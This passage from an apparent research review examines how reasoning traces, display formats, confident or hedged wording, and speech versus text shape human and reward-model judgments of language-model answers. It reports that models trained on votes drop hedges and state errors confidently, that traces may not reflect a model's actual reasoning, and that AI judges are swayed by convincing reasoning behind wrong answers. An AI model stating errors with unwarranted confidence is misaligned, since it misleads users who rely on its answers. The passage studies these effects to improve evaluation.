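| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
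| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that were correct. The published accuracy figures differ by up to 1.3 points from the values calculated from the acceptance rates, which is too little to matter here.

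An example with 100 answers, half of them right, shows how the columns relate. When each answer is shown with an argument in its favor, people accept 37 of the right answers and 29 of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is therefore 29 out of 66, or 43.9%. With the answer alone, they would accept about 30 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and false trust would be 27 out of 57, or about 47%. The argument leads people to accept about two more wrong answers, but false trust falls because they also accept about seven more right ones.

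False trust also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers were right and people who saw the trace accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would accept 67.5 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones on average, so false trust would be only 7.4%. False-trust figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the models were about equally accurate.

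### How much of the effect was persuasion

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that both produce more false trust than the answer alone. Their table contradicts the second claim, because false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer, which would mean that the trace helped them.

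A simple calculation from their figures gives a rough split between persuasion and information. Let $\Delta_R$ be the change in the share of right answers people accept, compared with seeing the answer alone, and $\Delta_W$ the same change for wrong answers. Then

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{\Delta_R + \Delta_W}{2}, \qquad \text{information} = \frac{\Delta_R - \Delta_W}{2}$$

If people just become more willing to accept answers, acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by the same amount and the information term is zero. The persuasion term is zero when acceptance of right answers rises by as much as acceptance of wrong answers falls.

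| Shown with the answer | $\Delta_R$ (points) | $\Delta_W$ (points) | Persuasion | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Summary of the trace | +5.6 | −3.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Argument for the answer | +13.6 | +3.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Arguments for and against | +7.3 | −7.3 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

By this measure, the trace informed people about as well as the two-sided arguments did, but it also made them more willing to accept any answer. The one-sided argument was the most persuasive but much less informative.

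Each condition had only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the margin of error on each change is about 13 or 14 points, and probably larger because each person made eight judgments. The gains in accepting right answers with the trace and the one-sided argument barely exceed that margin, and the other changes could all be due to chance. The experiment gives some evidence that reasoning helps people recognize right answers, but it is too small to rank the four kinds of explanation reliably.

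Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the actual traces. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). The question came after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

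The more closely good reasoning is tied to correct answers, the more a trace should change a reader's mind. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between the two, and other work showing that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Even a loose connection makes a trace worth reading, but a plausible trace should raise a reader's confidence in the answer only a little.

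### The formats people like and the errors they find

The reasoning format people like best may not be the one that helps them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. All the reasoning came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers used only problems that it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning. In this part of the study, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

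The table shows the three formats people most often chose as their favorite. A false alarm means someone reported an error in sound reasoning.

| Format | Favorite | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |

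The plan was the most popular format, but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain text. They located errors nearly as well in the subproblems format as in plain text, so breaking up a problem does not necessarily hide mistakes. Participants most often named subproblems as the best format for locating errors, although it had the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats.

The plan beat plain text by only two votes out of 50. Each percentage for false alarms is also based on fewer than 50 judgments, so those differences could easily be chance. The gap between the plan and plain text in locating errors is more convincing. But each format came from a different prompt, so the reasoning also varied in length and detail. For one of the three sets of problems, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, one of which was the subproblems, so the mix of problems people searched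 for errors was not the same in every format.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Eighty people each checked two right and two wrong answers to math problems. Those who saw the reasoning as separate, self-contained steps rated it more useful and easier to use than those who saw ordinary step-by-step text. They judged 62% of answers correctly, while those who saw the ordinary text judged 68% correctly, but this difference could be due to chance.

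Other structured displays do seem to help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 university students math solutions as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram. However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group. The results for identifying the faulty step are stronger evidence, because general suspicion would hardly help a student find it. Students found it 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text.

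Length may explain some of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues kept the underlying reasoning the same and added features such as colors and a way to move through the steps. Schröppel's self-contained steps made the model's output about three times as long. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long and repetitive, and some could not connect the premises to the conclusion. Structure that helps readers follow the reasoning could be useful, but perhaps not if it gives them much more to read.

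### Trusting a verdict one already agrees with

Readers may not check the steps carefully if they already like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one case, made up of an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the other cases, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied how confident the wording sounded, and made the verdict match the annotators' consensus label from a published dataset half the time.

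Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82. The table separates the results by verdict.

| Reasoning | Reported an error: verdict matched | Reported an error: verdict conflicted | Trust: verdict matched | Trust: verdict conflicted |
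|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted the model more when it reached the consensus verdict through contradictory reasoning (3.10) than when it reached the opposite verdict through sound reasoning (1.97). Flaws still lowered trust in answers that gave the consensus verdict, from 4.45 to around 3 when the reasoning contained a contradiction or made something up. But people often missed the flaws, and those who reported no error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

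Disagreement made people more suspicious without making them much better at finding errors. A conflicting verdict raised reports of a contradiction by 27 points, but it also raised false alarms about sound reasoning by 23 points. This suspicion is partly reasonable, because someone who is confident that a conclusion is wrong has grounds to doubt the argument for it, and moral questions have no answer key to settle the matter. It is still a problem for preference data, because a vote for such an answer may mostly reflect what the rater already believed.

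### What reasoning panels do to votes and reward models

People in these experiments judged one answer at a time, so the results do not show how many more votes an answer would win against a rival if it had a reasoning panel. If only one of two answers has a panel, any persuasive effect of the panel favors that answer. Giving both answers a panel does not fully solve the problem, because one model's reasoning may be more convincing than the other's even when it is no more accurate.

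An operator could add the reasoning panel to the leaderboard's style controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that already adjusts for loading time, length and formatting. But as with length, adjusting for the panel would also remove votes that the answer had earned on merit. To estimate how much to adjust, the operator would need a set of questions with known answers, with the reasoning shown for some and hidden for others.

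A reward model that scores only the final answer doesn't receive the reasoning panel shown to raters. If the panel helps raters recognize right answers, their more accurate votes still improve the reward model. Persuasion by the panel mostly adds noise, as other cues outside the text do, unless it tends to accompany a particular style of writing. The votes may also be hard to learn from. Suppose a rater chooses "14" over "12" after checking the calculation in the panel. The reward model receives only the question and the two numbers, so it can learn little from the vote unless it can solve the problem itself.

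Developers could include the reasoning in what the reward model scores, but automated judges can also accept wrong answers because of the reasoning behind them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked language models to judge answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. A small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of them when it received only the answers and 88.0% when it also received the reasoning. With the reasoning, the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 35.4% instead of 55.8%, and its verdicts were right more often. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it. These judges were general language models following a prompt, not reward models trained on human votes. If reward models respond similarly, training a language model against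 their scores would favor convincing reasoning even when the answer is wrong.

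## Confident and hedged wording

An answer can sound confident without giving any reasoning. "It's Canberra", "I'm certain it's Canberra" and "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Canberra" all give the same answer. The first is a plain statement, the second adds a strengthener (wording that marks certainty), and the third adds a hedge. These cues are in the text, so a reward model can learn them.

### How assertive answers hid their errors

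The best-known early experiment is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They collected one set of answers using the prompts alone and four using a short instruction before each prompt, hidden from the annotators. For two of those four sets, they told the models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic well, or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. For the other two, they varied complexity by asking for either simple words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms.

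Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One gave overall scores from 1 to 5, another marked whether each answer contained various types of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although this group also found simple answers less assertive.

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained. To check, the three researchers labeled 300 answers themselves and used those labels as the expert standard. The table excludes answers where the model refused the task. An inconsistency is a place where the answer misrepresents something in the prompt.

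| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones, but the researchers found the opposite. The crowd reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate in assertive answers, and at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious ones. Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported, even though the researchers found fewer in the complex answers.

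Hosking and colleagues took the most common of several people's judgments of each answer, so an error that only one person noticed usually didn't count. This is one reason the crowd's rates are low for every tone, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ between tones.

The model wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the answers differed in content as well as wording. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and described ordinary gin instead. Comparing the crowd's labels with the researchers' labels is meant to correct for these differences in content.

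The correction is imprecise. The 300 answers were spread over five conditions, so each of the researchers' rates is based on about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around 10 points. The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' rates was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, slightly more than chance would usually produce. It was 6 points wider than for answers with no instruction, which could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

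### Asking about one criterion at a time

An overall score can mix tone with accuracy, and asking about accuracy separately did not solve this problem in this experiment. The crowdworkers answered a yes-or-no question about factual errors, with instructions to judge each criterion separately and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Their answers still varied with the tone, much as the error labels on Compar:IA varied with the pace of the text.

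Hosking and colleagues found further evidence of this in an earlier part of their study, where they mixed in some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make an answer's facts less accurate, and the researchers had told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it influence every later judgment.

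Overall scores are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. When the researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. People who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. Specific questions can therefore direct raters' attention to accuracy, but tone may still affect how raters answer them.

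Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This is hard to interpret because good answers may sound more assertive. Annotators also saw the scale labeled as "persuasiveness" and rated how assertive and persuasive each answer was. A good answer is likely to be persuasive, so this wording may have produced some of the correlation.

### Hedges lose votes, but strengtheners do not win them

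Later research suggests that raters dislike hedges more than they like displays of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 Americans difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants had little else to judge by when they chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

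The researchers then gave similar openings to an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and recorded its scores.

| Opening | People relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengthened ones, which suggests that they interpret plain statements as confident. The reward model scored plain openings far above strengthened ones and gave hedged openings the lowest scores. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time, and a strengthened opening would do so 94% of the time.

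Zhou and colleagues examined the preference datasets used to train the reward model to see where these scores came from. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of winning texts and 5.02% of losing ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in losing texts (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The datasets therefore showed a preference against hedges but no preference for strengtheners.

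This fits the overall scores in the earlier experiment, where the cautious answers did worst and the assertive ones did only slightly better than those written with no instruction. The voters' dislike of hedging was mild, since a 9% disadvantage implies that a hedged text wins roughly 45% to 48% of comparisons with a plain one, depending on how one reads the percentage. The reward model's penalty was much larger, but the model scored fragments with no answer in them, so the penalty may differ in size for complete answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that newer reward models still penalize hedges in complete answers.

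Language models also sound more confident after training on human votes. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence, versions from before this training used more hedges than strengtheners, while versions from after it did the reverse. This can happen even if raters don't like strengtheners, because a model that has to express some level of confidence will tend to use them if training penalizes hedges more.

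Hosking and colleagues had found weaker evidence of the same kind. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's largest Command model when the two had equal quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

### Hedges in other languages

Most of this evidence concerns English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to express their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed each language's usual way of expressing confidence. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, while 96% of its English answers expressed moderate or strong confidence.

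The researchers then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each person saw trivia questions in both languages with the opening of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it. The table combines their choices with GPT-4o's error rate.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strengthened answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
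| GPT-4o's strengthened answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the first two rows to get the overreliance risk, the chance that a strengthened answer is wrong and the person relies on it. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That is reasonable for people who see only the opening words, but less so for people who can read the whole answer. The risk applies only to strengthened answers, so it does not measure how often people would be misled across all of a model's answers.

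Hedges are frequent in Japanese, but they may protect readers less than English hedges do. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Where hedging is routine, a hedge may be a weaker sign of how sure the speaker is. French and German hedges had about the same effect on people as English ones.

These choices were about whether to rely on an answer, so they don't measure how people would vote. But they suggest that the weight of a hedge, $\gamma$ in the vote equation, varies with the language. An operator who estimated a hedge penalty from English votes could easily overcorrect the votes of Japanese speakers.

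### Hedges in the right and wrong places

People can learn to use hedges well if they find out which answers were right. Zhou and colleagues turned their trivia task into a game of 50 rounds. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. In one version, the AI worded every right answer confidently and hedged every wrong one, and players made the best choice in 97% of rounds.

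In another version, the AI sounded certain in five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose well in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the AI's wording was reliable by then. When the AI hedged five right answers early on, players recovered almost completely, choosing well in 98% of the later rounds. Each version had only 25 players. Real users might do worse, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless participants.

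Raters usually vote without learning whether the answer was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges under similar conditions. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from 24 similar-looking ones. The person could not see which piece the AI had placed. Then 210 people in the United Kingdom read these exchanges and said how they would respond to the AI's latest move, for instance by accepting it or asking for an explanation.

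Different groups of people saw the same move with different messages about it. One group saw the AI's original message, and another saw that message with a precise description of the piece. Two more groups saw the description with a hedge added to some of the moves. For the first of these, the researchers hedged about half of the moves they knew were wrong and no others. For the second, they added hedges wherever the AI's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

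| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| With a description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, hedges from the AI's estimates | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The description helped them notice wrong pieces, even though it did not make the AI sound less sure. Adding the researchers' hedges helped further, reducing acceptance of the 36 hedged wrong moves from 59% with the description alone to 34%.

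The AI's estimates led to hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but this figure is only descriptive because there were so few moves and Poelitz and colleagues did not test it separately. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance.

The formula used above to separate persuasion from information in reasoning traces also applies to hedges. A negative persuasion score means that people became less willing to accept moves of any kind. Compared with the description alone, the researchers' hedges score −12.8 for persuasion and +7.9 for information. The hedges from the AI's estimates score −12.7 and −5.8, though the −5.8 is not reliably different from zero. Both sets made people about equally cautious, but only the researchers' hedges helped them tell right moves from wrong ones.

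The AI's estimates were a poor guide to its mistakes. Of the moves hedged on the basis of those estimates, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all its moves in these puzzles, so hedging at random would have worked nearly as well. People had no way to know this and took the hedges seriously.

### When preferring confidence makes sense

If two versions of an answer make the same claim, choosing the more confident one doesn't improve accuracy. But in ordinary votes the two answers often contradict each other, and a hedge may be a clue to which one is wrong.

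Research on human advisors suggests that people do not dislike uncertainty itself. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People judged advisors less favorably for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When people chose between advisors, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. One exception was that people disliked it when a confident advisor added "probably".

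The form of a hedge also matters when an AI gives the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. According to the summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges made participants less confident in the AI's answers and less willing to act on them, but made participants' own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. A phrase like "I'm not sure" may lower a rating because it suggests, sometimes correctly, that the speaker knows little.

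Hedging in an AI answer is some evidence that the answer is wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, and recorded the hedges the models added without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject therefore has good reason to choose the unhedged answer.

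To see how good this reason is, take a pair in which exactly one answer has a hedge and exactly one is right. Let $h_W$ be the share of wrong answers with a hedge and $h_R$ the share of right answers with one. If the two answers are independent, the odds that the unhedged answer is the right one are

$$\frac{h_W\,(1-h_R)}{h_R\,(1-h_W)} = \frac{0.247 \times 0.889}{0.111 \times 0.753} \approx 2.6$$

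The unhedged answer is right in about 72% of such pairs. Two answers to the same question are not fully independent, since a hard question can make both models hedge and fail. But when Sadi and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and models, the corresponding ratio was 2.45, which gives nearly the same result.

The rule is much less useful for judging a single answer. Because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, a reader who took the absence of a hedge as a sign of accuracy would miss most of the errors. Removing the key detail from a question raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but wrong answers were not reliably more likely to have a hedge (27.3% compared with 22.3%).

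The rule also goes wrong when neither answer is right. Fein and colleagues propose an ideal order for a reward model that can judge the answers: a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Now take all pairs with one hedged and one unhedged answer, again assuming independence:

| Hedged answer | Unhedged answer | Share of pairs | Does choosing the unhedged answer fit the ideal order? |
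|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 38% | Yes |
| Right | Right | 22% | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26% | No |
| Right | Wrong | 14% | No |

In the third row, both answers are wrong, so following the rule doesn't make the rater's choice any less accurate. But the recorded vote rewards a model for stating an error plainly instead of expressing doubt. These pairs make up about a quarter of the total.

A rater who follows the rule also overstates the evidence, because the unhedged answer gets 100% of their votes but is right in 72% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. A rater who can check the answers doesn't need the rule and should vote for a correct hedged answer over a confident wrong one.

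### What happens when a model learns the rule

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with hedges and errors at the rates that Sadi and colleagues measured:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 62 | 110 | 172 |
| Unhedged | 494 | 334 | 828 |

A user looks up every hedged answer and relies on the rest. They look up 172 answers and avoid 110 mistakes. They rely on 828 answers, of which 334 are wrong, so false trust is about 40%.

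Suppose raters who can't check answers vote for unhedged ones, and a developer trains a reward model on their votes. The language model can raise its score by replacing wrong answers with right ones, but it may not be able to produce them. It can also raise its score by leaving out "I'm not sure, but", which doesn't require a better answer. If the developer samples two versions of an answer that differ only in the hedge and keeps the one with the higher score, they will always keep the unhedged version, however small the penalty for hedging.

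In the extreme case, training removes all 172 hedges and changes nothing else. The user has no reason to look anything up, so they rely on all 1,000 answers, including 444 wrong ones. They make 110 more mistakes than before, and false trust rises to about 44%. They also skip 172 searches, 62 of which would only have confirmed a right answer.

Raters treated hedging as evidence that an answer was wrong. This worked because the original model hedged more often when it was wrong. Training on their ratings breaks this connection because it rewards the model for removing hedges even if the answer stays the same. Once the hedges are gone, raters can no longer use them to judge answers.

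The harm in this example is limited because the original hedges caught only a quarter of the errors. Suppose instead the model hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Its hedges would save the user from 355 of the 444 mistakes. But by the formula above, the odds in favor of an unhedged answer would rise from 2.6 to 76, so it would be right in about 99% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. Raters who couldn't check the answers would have an even better reason to vote against hedges, and training on those votes would remove a much more useful warning.

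## The same answer read or heard

Listeners to a voice assistant get the same words as readers would, but they can't skim, and they hear a particular voice. Developers who need preference data for speech often convert text conversations to synthetic speech. This assumes that people want the same answers in both forms.

Hearing two answers instead of reading them can change which one people prefer, even when the same voice reads both, because listeners may care more or less than readers about features such as length. If the voices differ, that difference can also affect the ratings.

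An early test suggested that listeners have less patience with long answers than readers do. For *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 80 questions and asked people to read or listen to the answers and rate them. On a scale from 0 to 2, helpfulness averaged 1.95 in both forms, and relevance and correctness barely changed. Ratings of length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, mostly because listeners found answers too long. Listeners also rated the amount of information and ease of understanding slightly lower. People rated one answer at a time, so these results don't show how often listening changes which of two answers people prefer.

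### One hundred pairs in text and speech

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested this directly in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models. The speech program Kokoro read all 200 answers in the same neutral female voice, and the researchers checked the recordings for mispronunciations.

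The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to text or audio. Excluding those who failed an attention check left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Most people judged 20 pairs, so each answer got about nine ratings as text and nine as audio. Both groups read the earlier conversation, then read or heard the two answers one after the other, in an order that varied between people. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. Everyone rated both answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or a tie.

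| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating gap when a person chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median rating gap when a person chose a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Extra points for a longer answer (per standard deviation of length) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

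For each prompt, the researchers counted the answer with the higher average rating as the winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. They agreed more often when both groups had a clear preference.

The narrower gaps in audio don't affect an ordinary vote, which records only the winner. They matter if a developer uses a fixed cutoff to convert ratings into votes. A rule that treats any gap under 25 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' stated preferences, but fewer than half of the readers'.

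Longer answers received higher ratings whether people read or heard them, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. That difference is only just statistically significant. Both groups also favored whichever answer came second, by about 3 points. Showing text answers side by side can reduce this kind of order effect, but people can't listen to two long recordings at once.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

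Two groups of people can choose different winners even if text and speech make no difference, because ratings vary from person to person. Broukhim and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from raters' habits or chance. It is 0 if the ratings reveal nothing about the answers and 1 if every rater gives an answer the same score. Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel. If one rating has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ ratings has

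$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)\,R_1}$$

By this formula, three listeners or four readers bring reliability above 0.5, the threshold for moderate reliability in a common guideline. With about nine raters per format, audio ratings pass the guideline's 0.75 threshold for good reliability, and text ratings fall just short. The difference in reliability between the formats could be due to chance.

These figures make the disagreement between readers and listeners look real. Suppose both groups had identical underlying preferences and the reliabilities in the table applied to the gap between two answers. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the groups would choose the same winner for

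$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{0.81\times 0.74}\approx 78\%$$

of the prompts, far more than 53%.

But this calculation overstates how reliable the ratings are for choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The intraclass correlation reflects how well people distinguish all 200 answers, including an excellent answer to one prompt from a poor answer to another. Two answers to the same prompt can be much harder to tell apart.

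In a further analysis of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split the raters in each group into random halves and compared the halves' winning answers. Two halves of the readers agreed on 54% of prompts, and two halves of the listeners on 56%. Full groups are larger and therefore more consistent, but when applied to these figures, the two formulas above predict that readers and listeners with identical preferences would agree on only about 59% of prompts. This estimate is rough, and ratings of these 30 prompts were less reliable than ratings of the full set. Still, the margin of error around the headline figure of 53% runs from about 43% to 63%, which includes 59%, so that figure alone does not show that readers and listeners want different answers.

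A test that uses the size of each person's rating gap, instead of only which answer won, gives better evidence. The average gaps for a prompt differed between readers and listeners by more than the variation among individual raters would predict (p < 0.001). The estimated effect of hearing the answers instead of reading them varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so speech shifted some preferences considerably toward one answer and others hardly at all.

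For comparison, chance alone would move the difference between the two groups' average gaps by about 14 points. This estimate is based on the variation among raters of the 30 prompts and assumes that a person's errors in rating the two answers are independent. Real effects and noise therefore seem to be similar in size, and the test doesn't show which of the 47 changes in winner are real. Each answer also had only one recording, so some shifts may come from that recording and not from listening in general.

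Some of the clearest changes involved prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation. The winner changed for 68% of these 40 prompts and for 35% of the others. Noise alone should change the winner for at most about half of prompts, so the 68% suggests real reversals, although it is only slightly above the range that chance would usually produce.

### What changed for listeners

The prompts on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggest some reasons. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts (82 to 48), but listeners preferred the single fact (91 to 58). One listener complained that the longer answer had strayed from the question.

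Another answer recommended something to watch, then continued with an invented conversation. Readers rated it about as highly as the alternative (68 to 66), though one called the addition "extra junk". Listeners, who had to hear all of it, rated the answer much lower (34 to 75). Speech can also make a fault harder to notice. Readers marked down a wrestling story that broke off partway through, while listeners preferred it to a complete but duller one. These examples are the most extreme out of 100, so chance probably exaggerates the differences.

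People's written reasons are consistent with this. Listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often, while readers mentioned "detail" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners judge whether an answer serves the person, while readers examine its content more closely.

Listeners also rated the sound of each recording separately from the content. When someone rated the sound one standard deviation higher, they tended to rate the content about 8 points higher. This suggests that, as with assertive wording, asking about a feature separately did not stop it from affecting other ratings. But the influence may have run the other way, with people rating the sound more generously when they liked the answer.

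### Changing the voice

The narrower gaps in audio might have come from Kokoro's neutral voice. To check, Broukhim and colleagues had new groups of 15 to 17 people rate 30 of the prompts in three other voices, bringing the total to four voices from three speech engines.

| Form | Engine | Pitch variation (original = 1) | Words per minute | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | – | 41.4 |
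| Original female voice | Kokoro | 1.00 | 158 | 29.3 |
| Male voice | Kokoro | 1.47 | 144 | 28.1 |
| Second female voice | Qwen3-TTS | 1.08 | 131 | 26.1 |
| Default voice | Chatterbox | 1.90 | 200 | 36.7 |

The gaps were still narrower than in text with the male voice and the second female voice, so the narrowing is not limited to one speaker or engine. The Chatterbox voice, which varied most in pitch, produced a gap closer to the one in text. This may mean that expressive speech helps listeners tell answers apart, but the Chatterbox voice was also much faster and came from a different speaker and engine. Its gap did not differ reliably from the gap in text or the gap with the original voice. These comparisons concern the size of the gap, so they don't show whether a new voice would change which answer wins.

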